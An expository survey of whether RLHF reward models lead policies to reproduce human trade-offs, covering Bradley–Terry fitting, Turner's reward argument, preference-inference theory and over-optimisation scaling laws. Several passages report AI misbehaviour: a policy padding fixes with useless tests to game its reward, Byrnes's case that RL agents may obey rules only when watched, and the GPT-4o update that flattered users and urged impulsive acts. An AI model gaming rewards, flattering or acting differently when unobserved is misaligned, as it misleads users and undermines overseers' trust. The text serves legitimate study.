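# Whether learned reward models lead policies to reproduce human trade-offs between competing goals

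## What it means for a policy to reproduce a human trade-off

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, and a neural network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to score each output and predict which of two a person would prefer. The AI system then learns to produce outputs that score well. Researchers call this system the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible output a probability. People's preferences contain trade-offs, such as honesty against kindness or a better result against the extra work it takes, and researchers disagree about whether a policy trained this way makes these trade-offs as people do.

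A developer asks a coding assistant to fix the order page of a web shop, which crashes whenever a customer leaves the date field blank. The assistant can add four lines that catch the empty value, which the developer can review in five minutes. Or it can rewrite the date handling across nine files and add tests, which would take over an hour to review but prevent several other crashes that nobody has noticed yet. Many developers would choose the larger repair on a quiet day, but hardly any would if the shop were down at eleven at night.

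### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and marked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs they declined. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious scoring formula.

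With language models, the people making the comparisons, called raters, read text instead of watching clips. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 model. The developers started with a base model, a network that had learned to predict the next word of web text. They tuned it on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, most of them written by people. Then they collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to them. Finally, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher-scoring answers.

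The fitting step rests on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write *x* for the bug report, *A* and *B* for two candidate fixes, and *r* for the score. The chance that a rater prefers *A* is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log *P* over all comparisons. If 65 raters in 100 prefer the thorough repair, the best fit puts its score about 0.6 above the patch's. The scores can therefore hold some information about how divided people were, but they hold less about how strongly each person felt, because most developers reduce graded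 answers to a win or loss, which counts "slightly better" the same as "far better".

The policy's training usually has two parts, a reward and a charge:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Training seeks the policy π whose outputs *y*, on prompts drawn from the training set *D*, have the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for differing from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference by drawing outputs from the policy being trained and averaging the logarithm of how much more probable they are under that policy than under the reference policy. The larger the penalty's weight β, the closer the policy stays to the reference policy, even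 when moving further away would raise its score. Developers add the penalty because heavy training on a learned score can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense, as a later chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. As Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his course on the subject, DPO starts from the solution of the penalised objective. This solution relates an output's score to the ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference policies, so the ratio can replace the score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

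### Rate, spread and response to context

A trade-off rate is how much of one good a chooser gives up for one more unit of another. In an invented example, developers choose between fixes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. On an ordinary day, their score for a fix falls by 0.02 for each minute of reviewing and rises by 0.6 for each future crash it prevents, so their trade-off rate is 0.6 divided by 0.02, or 30 minutes per crash. If the thorough repair takes 60 more minutes to review than the patch and prevents three more crashes, it scores 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 points higher, and 65% of developers choose it. When the shop is down, each minute lowers the score three times as much. The rate drops to 10 minutes per crash, the repair scores 1.8 points lower than the patch, and 14% choose it.

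A policy could reproduce this pattern in three senses. It could have the same trade-off rate as people, becoming indifferent between patch and repair at the same point. It could have the same spread of choices, delivering the repair in 65% of ordinary cases because 65% of developers want it. Or its choices could change as people's do when the context changes, here when the shop goes down. A policy can match people in one of these senses but not another, as a few imaginary policies show.

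| Who chooses | Thorough repair, ordinary day | Thorough repair, shop down |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 65% | 14% |
| Policy with every weight multiplied by ten | 99.8% | almost 0% |
| Policy that ignores the outage | 65% | 65% |
| Policy with a fixed bonus of 2.4 points for thoroughness | 95% | 65% |

Multiplying every weight by ten leaves their ratio alone. That policy still gives up exactly 30 minutes per crash on an ordinary day and 10 during an outage, so its trade-off rate is perfect, yet the 35% of developers who wanted the patch on an ordinary day almost never get it. The policy that ignores the outage matches both the rate and the spread on ordinary days and fails as soon as the context changes. The policy with the fixed bonus is far too thorough everywhere, but the outage costs the repair the same 2.4 points that it costs in the developers' own scoring. (Counted in percentage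 points, its choices move by 30 and the developers' by 51, so a claim about equal change means little until someone names the unit.)

Whether a policy should match the spread in human choices probably depends on why the minority chose differently. If the minority has different needs, such as developers who work alone and have no hour to spare for a review, a policy that always delivers the repair fails the same people every time. If the minority choices are slips and careless clicks, a policy that matches the spread reproduces mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for the second possibility by fitting their reward function on the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Comparisons alone seldom settle which explanation is right, because a slip and a considered minority view look the same in the data.

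A researcher who records only the most frequent choice in each situation would not detect the error in the policy whose weights are ten times too large, because that policy picks the repair on ordinary days and the patch during an outage, as the majority does.

### Approving work and doing it

So far "what people choose" has covered both what they prefer when judging finished work and what they do when the work is their own. A rater who compares the two fixes did not write either of them and won't maintain the shop, so the more thorough fix takes none of her own time. A developer who fixes the bug herself has to spend more hours to be thorough. The same person might approve of the repair as a rater but ship the patch as the developer.

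RLHF relies on human judgments because Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviours that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert argues more generally that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Demonstrations are the usual source of evidence about what people do. Imitation learning copies the demonstrated behaviour directly, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) remark in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related.

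Neither record should be called the true preference. A team's history of quick patches may reflect a sound judgment of what an hour is worth, or tiredness that led to choices its members would reject the next morning. A rater's vote for the repair may reflect a considered view, her instructions, or merely the fact that she doesn't have to do the extra work. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow such guidance or their own values. People's preferences also change with experience, as Lambert and colleagues stress, while reinforcement learning treats the reward as stable.

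The InstructGPT recipe used both kinds of evidence, first written examples and then comparisons. In later recipes, the examples come largely from other AI systems. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert also describes, used about a million examples, mostly synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes using recordings of two other companies' models repairing software. The developers filtered these recordings with rules, one of which flagged any run that edited code without running tests. Such data shows what a model did and what engineers were willing to keep, so it reflects human behavior only indirectly.

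### Where learned reward models are still in use

Human judgements can shape a policy through a reward model only where developers still train the policy on one. Since about 2024, developers have moved much of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) to verifiable rewards, which come from a check, such as whether an output passes a test, instead of a learned model of preferences. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls such rewards the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) says that reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage of post-training.

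Training for coding has also largely moved to automatic checks. To train the software specialist behind Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA let a model work in a code repository, ran hidden tests on the result and gave either the full reward or none. In the web shop example, if the tests cover only the blank date field, the patch and the repair both earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which is better. If the tests also cover the unnoticed crashes, the patch earns nothing, whatever the time of day. In both cases, the only view of the trade-off that affects the reward is that of whoever wrote the tests.

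Learned reward models are still used for conversation, tone, style and general helpfulness, where no check exists. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a model trained on preference pairs for tasks that no verifier can score. DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented early recipe for a reasoning model, mixed the two kinds of reward in its last stage. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning that sends each sample either to a verifier or to a reward model. The developers then train several specialists and distil them into a single model, which learns to match each specialist's word probabilities on that specialist's kind of prompt. The alignment specialist, trained mainly by RLHF with newly collected preference data, supplied the signal for 20% of the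 prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. The agentic and reasoning specialists together supplied it for 60% of the prompts in the first round.

Several of these reports use a newer type of reward model, a generative one, which is a language model that writes out a judgement before it gives its scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalise better than traditional Bradley–Terry ones and are harder for a policy to exploit. Lambert notes that they tend to trail existing reward models on the standard evaluations. Both claims can be true, because accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is different from resistance to exploitation by a policy in training. Generative reward models are still based on people's preferences, and the policy still receives a number. The generative model for Nemotron 3 Ultra can judge a pair of answers on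 several principles at once, but only its overall scores reach the policy. Developers also add their own weights. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a bonus for concise answers that no rater supplied.

Several recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have also dropped the KL penalty, though most RLHF implementations still had one in 2026. Lambert connects the change to verifiable rewards, which are much less prone to over-optimisation (training past the point where a higher score still means a better result). Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations that publish their methods, much of it from NVIDIA. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of theirs.

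A present-day coding assistant may thus get its balance between patch and repair from several sources, and researchers disagree about which matters most. Some think a policy picks up human trade-offs from raters' comparisons as it learns to satisfy the raters. Others think optimisation disrupts those trade-offs, because a policy that maximises a learned score ends up at a balance the raters never chose. A third group thinks pretraining sets the balance, because the base model absorbs human trade-offs from human text and later feedback only adjusts or brings out what is already there.

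## The case that human judgements carry their trade-offs into the policy

Two separate arguments support the view that a policy picks up human trade-offs from raters' comparisons. One treats each comparison as a measurement of what people will give up to get something else. The other, from the AI researcher Alex Turner, starts from how reward changes a network during training.

### Reading trade-off rates from choices

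Inverse reinforcement learning was developed partly because trade-offs are hard to specify. A driver balances speed against comfort and safety, but would struggle to say exactly how much weight each gets. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an expert maximises a weighted sum of known features and looked for weights that would explain the expert's behaviour. Their algorithm may never find the expert's true weights, but its policy performs nearly as well as the expert when judged by those unknown weights. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, applied this approach to a robotic car and inferred good trade-offs between the costs of different paths from a few demonstrated drives.

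Comparisons can also show how developers trade review time against crashes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of a choice equals the difference in scores. Suppose developers compare two fixes that prevent the same crashes, one of which takes 50 minutes longer to review, and 73% choose the quicker one. The log-odds are 1, so each extra minute lowers a fix's score by 0.02 points. As before, 65% choose the thorough repair over the patch, which gives the repair a lead of 0.6 points even though its 60 extra minutes lower its score by 1.2. The three extra crashes it prevents must therefore add 1.8 points, or 0.6 each, so developers treat preventing one crash as worth 30 minutes of review.

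The weights also apply to fixes that nobody has compared. A repair that took 100 minutes longer than the patch and prevented the same three crashes would score 0.2 points lower, so about 45% of developers should choose it. A policy that learned to maximise these scores would switch from the repair to the patch when the extra time reached 90 minutes, the point at which developers are evenly split. It would do this even in code where it had no developer's fix to copy. The main attraction of inferring a reward instead of imitating behaviour is that the reward can be applied to cases outside the examples.

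A real reward model is a neural network that takes the whole output as input, so nobody can simply read off the weight it gives each goal. There is still some evidence that human comparisons can teach a policy to balance goals. Christiano and colleagues trained policies on standard robotics and Atari tasks while hiding each task's scoring formula from the learner. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of comparisons by non-experts were enough to learn most of the tasks. The robotics formulas combined distances, positions and velocities, so a policy that scored well on them had learned at least a workable balance from the comparisons. On some tasks, the policy trained on comparisons did better than one trained on the formula itself.

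Comparisons have one clear advantage over demonstrations, which is that a rater who picks one of two fixes on a screen leaves little doubt about the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about what else a person could have done. In the extreme case, the robot interprets the person's feedback as the worst option available to her and updates towards the opposite of what she wants.

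### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the common picture of a trained agent that pursues reward. It concerns policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, long the default for RLHF. These algorithms change the network's weights so that outputs with above-average scores become more probable. In its simplest form, the change after one output is

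$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and *b* for the average score. The score sets only the direction and size of the change. In Turner's example, a robot receives reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment its network is presumably processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens whatever led from seeing rubbish to picking it up. Nothing in the update requires the robot to represent reward at all, let alone to want it. Turner therefore describes reward as a reinforcement schedule, and denies that it tells the agent how good each outcome is.

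Turner was writing about what agents come to pursue, and applying this to human trade-offs is an inference. Suppose raters favour patches when the shop is down and thorough repairs on quiet days. Training would then strengthen whatever led from outage reports to short fixes and, separately, whatever led from ordinary reports to a search for related crashes. The policy could end up with habits tied to particular contexts, without maximising any single quantity across all of them. Developers may well work this way too, since few of them calculate a trade-off rate in minutes per crash. Such a policy would change its choices with the context as people do, even if neither had a stable trade-off rate.

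Turner has narrowed the argument since publishing it. In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not learn a model of the world to plan with. The argument does not apply to a system that generates a hundred answers and delivers the one with the highest score, because that system maximises the score by construction. In November 2022, Turner also withdrew a stronger claim, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because this does not hold for policy gradients in general. Turner replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The essay also leaves open what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, as RLHF for language models does.

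### Different values behind the same choices

The calculation of 30 minutes per crash assumed that developers choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and that the comparisons varied enough to separate the effect of minutes from that of crashes. If the second assumption fails, better data can solve the problem. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data for a language model. If every fix in the data took 20 extra minutes for each crash it prevented, weights of 0.6 per crash and 0.02 per minute would predict the same votes as weights of 0.4 and 0.01, though the first pair implies 30 minutes per crash and the second 40. A few comparisons in which minutes and crashes varied separately would distinguish the two pairs.

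No amount of data can correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the same behaviour. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that behaviour.

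In a less artificial case, two developers, Anna and Beth, both lose 0.02 points for each minute of review. Anna values a prevented crash at 0.6 points and estimates future crashes correctly. Beth values one at 1.2 points but notices only half the crashes that a fix would prevent. A prevented crash therefore adds 0.6 points to the score behind either developer's vote, so they vote alike on every pair, and a reward model trained on either's votes learns to accept 30 minutes of review per prevented crash. By her own values, Beth would accept 60 minutes. Both will usually refuse a repair that takes two hours longer to review and prevents three crashes, but Beth is wrong to refuse it because it takes only 40 extra minutes per prevented crash.

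The difference matters only when the policy goes beyond reproducing their votes, which was the reason for inferring a reward. Suppose the assistant begins to attach a list of the crashes that each fix would prevent. Beth stops undercounting and accepts longer repairs, while Anna goes on as before. New votes would reveal the change, but someone would still have to decide whether the list had corrected a mistake of Beth's or led her to make one.

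One might hope to choose between such explanations by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that it favours absurd ones. A person who wants nothing and just behaves as she does is about as simple as an explanation can get. So is a person who wants precisely whatever she does. Worse, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. Beth might hate preventing crashes, love long reviews and unfailingly pick what she likes least. (Their claim that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones rests on mostly qualitative arguments, and they label it a conjecture.)

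They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. RLHF makes such assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model treats mistakes as random and rarer when the options differ more in reward, which fits a careless click better than Beth's consistent undercounting. Christiano and colleagues added up reward over each clip without discounting, which they note could mean assuming that the rater doesn't care when things happen in the clip.

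The theorem is about an observer who assumes nothing, so it leaves open how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions they consider reasonable under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so improving that model would steadily improve the inferred reward.

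In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various known biases and inferred their rewards from their behaviour. The usual assumption that people are rational apart from random noise harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases even made the reward easier to infer. In one case, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a poor reward nearby because she cannot see the better one further off. An observer who assumes she is rational apart from random noise concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Methods that learn a person's biases along with what she wants can help, although *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work of this kind assumes her way of choosing never changes.

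### Changing how people express a preference

If people's answers depend on how they choose as well as on what they value, it should be possible to change the answers without changing the values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), using a delivery game on a grid. They taught all participants the same scoring, with points for coins, a large bonus for reaching the destination and a penalty for each move. The participants then compared pairs of short drives. Because the researchers had set the scoring, they knew which values the answers were supposed to express.

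People can sensibly judge a drive by its partial return or by its regret. Partial return is the sum of the points earned along the way, and most RLHF methods assume that people go by this. Regret is how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. A van that collects two coins while heading away from the destination may have both a higher partial return and a higher regret than a van that drives straight towards it.

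The researchers tried three ways to push people towards one rule or the other, with participants assigned at random. First, they displayed each drive's partial return or regret on the screen. Second, they taught people to calculate one of the two and choose by it, and repeated this with the comparisons in a different game. Third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The last two columns of the table show the share of choices that agreed with the intended rule.

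| Intervention | Intended rule | People (treated / control) | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
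| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, regret described people's choices better than partial return, the standard assumption. Rewording the question to favour partial return moved choices about ten percentage points towards it, but rewording it to favour regret had no reliable effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, neither rewording reliably had its intended effect, and one significantly shifted answers towards a rule it was not meant to promote. People also followed rules they only partly agreed with. In the original game, people trained on partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, while those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of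 the time.

The researchers then fitted a reward function to each set of answers and checked how often the best policy for that reward played the game almost perfectly. Answers that fitted the assumed rule better usually gave a better reward function, but training on partial return in the original game gave poor rewards even though the raters had followed the rule well. Both drives in a pair had the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward for every step did not change how they compared, though it could change whether finishing the game was worthwhile. Only pairs in which one drive ended early could determine that constant, and the randomly generated drives supplied too few, so the answers did not establish how finishing trades off against carrying on. Adding 50 artificial pairs of this kind made near-perfect play more common.

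Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests counted judgements instead of people, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most RLHF for language models scores a single response, where the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. The experiments are therefore most relevant to agents that work through many steps, such as a coding assistant in a repository. Two groups of raters with the same values could give such an assistant different trade-offs because their instructions differed. This is partly good news for developers who want trade-offs to carry over, because rewriting a question is far easier than modelling every human bias.

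### Building a human bias into training

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) instead build a human bias into the policy's training. They start from prospect theory, which holds that people deciding under risk give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. In their illustration, a gamble has a 20% chance of paying $100 and a 60% chance of paying $50, but the player treats these chances as 30% and 50%. Liu and colleagues assume that people misjudge the probability of each of a language model's outputs in the same way.

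Clipping, a feature of PPO and the related algorithm GRPO, is provably a limiting case of sampling tokens (words or parts of words) according to such distorted probabilities. Engineers introduced clipping only to keep training stable, by limiting the effect of tokens whose probability has already moved a long way. Humanline training extends the idea by replacing the reference model every few steps with the policy's previous version. It also confines the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for each token to a set range, 0.22 to 4.48 in the main experiments, before computing anything else.

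The gains were large for training on a fixed collection of outputs, which takes less compute than sampling new outputs from the policy as it learns but usually works less well. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on new outputs beat a frontier model at following instructions 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as one trained on the fixed collection. Humanline training on the fixed collection closed that gap, mostly through the updates to the reference model. In mathematics, humanline training let a smaller model sample new data 64 times less often and still reach the same accuracy of about 59%.

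None of these results tests whether the policy balances competing goals as people do. Liu and colleagues took the shape of the distortion from experiments with money, not from raters reading text, and they acknowledge that it may not transfer. GPT-4.1, rather than people, judged the instruction-following answers. The method also helped in mathematics, where answers are checked for correctness, so its benefit may come largely from steadier training. The researchers suggest that human perception could matter even there, because the model reasons in language. At most, humanline training shows that an assumption about human perception can lead to a useful algorithm.

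### Whether training selects for high scores anyway

An obvious objection to Turner's argument is that enough training should make a policy behave like a maximiser of its score, whatever habits it starts with, because training keeps the changes that raise that score.

Turner accepts that training selects for reward but denies that trained agents must therefore seek it. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced people who care about food, friends and dogs, and few people try to maximise their number of descendants. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the highest-scoring policy, but Turner thinks they don't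 support the objection because they assume that the agent explores far more than any real one could, since an agent that had to try everything once would soon destroy itself.

The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something need not produce a desire for it, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in neural networks. The point about red objects is stronger, but it also counts against the idea that human trade-offs carry over. If every report of an outage in the training data contains the word "urgent", a policy that patches whenever that word appears earns the same scores as one that responds to the outage. It will match the raters throughout training, then begin a nine-file rewrite when someone reports that the shop is down without using the word.

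Errors in the reward model can spread in the same way. If it scores long answers slightly too high, each update makes long answers a little more probable, whether or not the policy represents the score. The policy can therefore over-optimise the score without having high scores as a goal. Turner's argument gives some reason to doubt that a trained policy will seek high scores in situations unlike its training, but much less reason to trust the balance it learned where the scores were wrong.

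Turner also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward, since tasks as different as mazes and sonnets have reward in common, although it would reinforce the rewarded activities just as strongly. Today's assistants are post-trained on conversation, code, mathematics and tool use, which is about as broad as training gets.

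## The case that optimising a learned score upsets the balance

A reward model can predict raters' choices well and still lead a policy to a balance that the raters would reject. It is most accurate for outputs like the limited set it was trained on, but reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards outputs with higher scores. Some of those outputs score highly only because the reward model overrates them, and such errors affect the results more as training pushes harder for high scores. The errors rarely affect all goals equally. If the reward model overrates thoroughness, for example, being more thorough becomes the easiest way to raise the score, and the policy does so even when its outputs become longer or take up more of the developer's time.

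In the web shop example, suppose the reward model has correctly learned to subtract 0.02 points for each minute of review but cannot directly count the crashes a fix will prevent. In the fixes that raters compared, each prevented crash came with three new tests, so the reward model adds 0.2 points per test instead of 0.6 per crash. The two rules give those fixes the same scores. But a test takes only five minutes to review, which subtracts 0.1 points, so every further test raises the score by 0.1 whether or not it prevents a crash. A policy that adds 40 useless tests gains 4 points from the reward model but loses 4 under the developers' own scoring, because they have 200 more minutes of code to review and no fewer crashes.

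This is a case of Goodhart's law, which began as the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what people want. Over-optimisation also differs from preference collapse, in which a policy almost always chooses the majority's option although people are divided. Preference collapse can happen even when the scores are accurate.

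### Ruthless maximisers and human approval

Some researchers make a wider version of this argument about AI systems far more capable than today's. Steven Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) describes two camps. One expects powerful AIs to seek power and ruthlessly do whatever brings about the outcomes they want. The other replies that neither people nor language models behave like that, and accuses the first camp of getting lost in abstract theory. The first camp answers that its critics mindlessly assume the future will be like the present. Byrnes belongs to the first camp, but thinks it should explain why people aren't ruthless.

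Byrnes's own explanation is that the human brain has what he calls Approval Reward. People feel good when someone they are dealing with is pleased with them, or when they imagine the approval of friends or people they admire. They therefore take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. The rewards used in AI training almost always depend on what a system does, not on what it is thinking. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. He expects the robot to end up wanting to be noticed following rules, which would leave it free to break them when nobody is watching.

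Language models learn largely by imitating people, and they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in humans. Optimists take this as a reason for hope, while pessimists answer that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to reach general intelligence. He thinks agents that learn mainly by reinforcement will lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

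In the comments on the post, one reader objects that sophisticated systems need not act as maximisers, and that developers already seem to be building some that don't. Byrnes answers that imitation cannot take a system far beyond existing human knowledge, and that the only known ways of making an AI superhuman at Go produce maximisers. RLHF combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Byrnes's argument explains why the reinforcement learning might undo some of what a model learned by imitation, but he doesn't measure how much.

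### Measuring over-optimisation

Finding the point where more training begins to do harm would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised policies against a proxy, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

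They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the results fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

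The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than the starting policy's, even though the proxy score has kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

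As the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, *b* fell smoothly, so larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

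Simple random error would not produce this decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, an answer four points above average on the proxy would be two points above average on the gold score. Selecting for higher proxy scores would therefore still raise the gold score, but by half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, a reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped being useful. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

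These curves show when the answers got worse but not which goals suffered, because the gold score is a single number. The set-up also leaves out rater error, since the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

Later work has extended the result to other training methods and to larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

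Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks doing harm. Each doubling of the data therefore adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence that a policy can usefully spend.

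The experiments on the effect of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although log *M* without the square root fit almost as well. If the improvement is proportional to √log *M*, the 500-fold increase from the smallest dataset to the largest raises it by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs testing with human preferences and with policies that change during training.

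### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model agreed in awe. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

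OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

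An invented example shows how this can happen without a change in either signal. Someone asks about a reckless plan to quit her job. The main signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.75 points higher overall. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the main signal has less than 60% of the weight, so a modest change in weights near that point could reverse the policy's usual answer.

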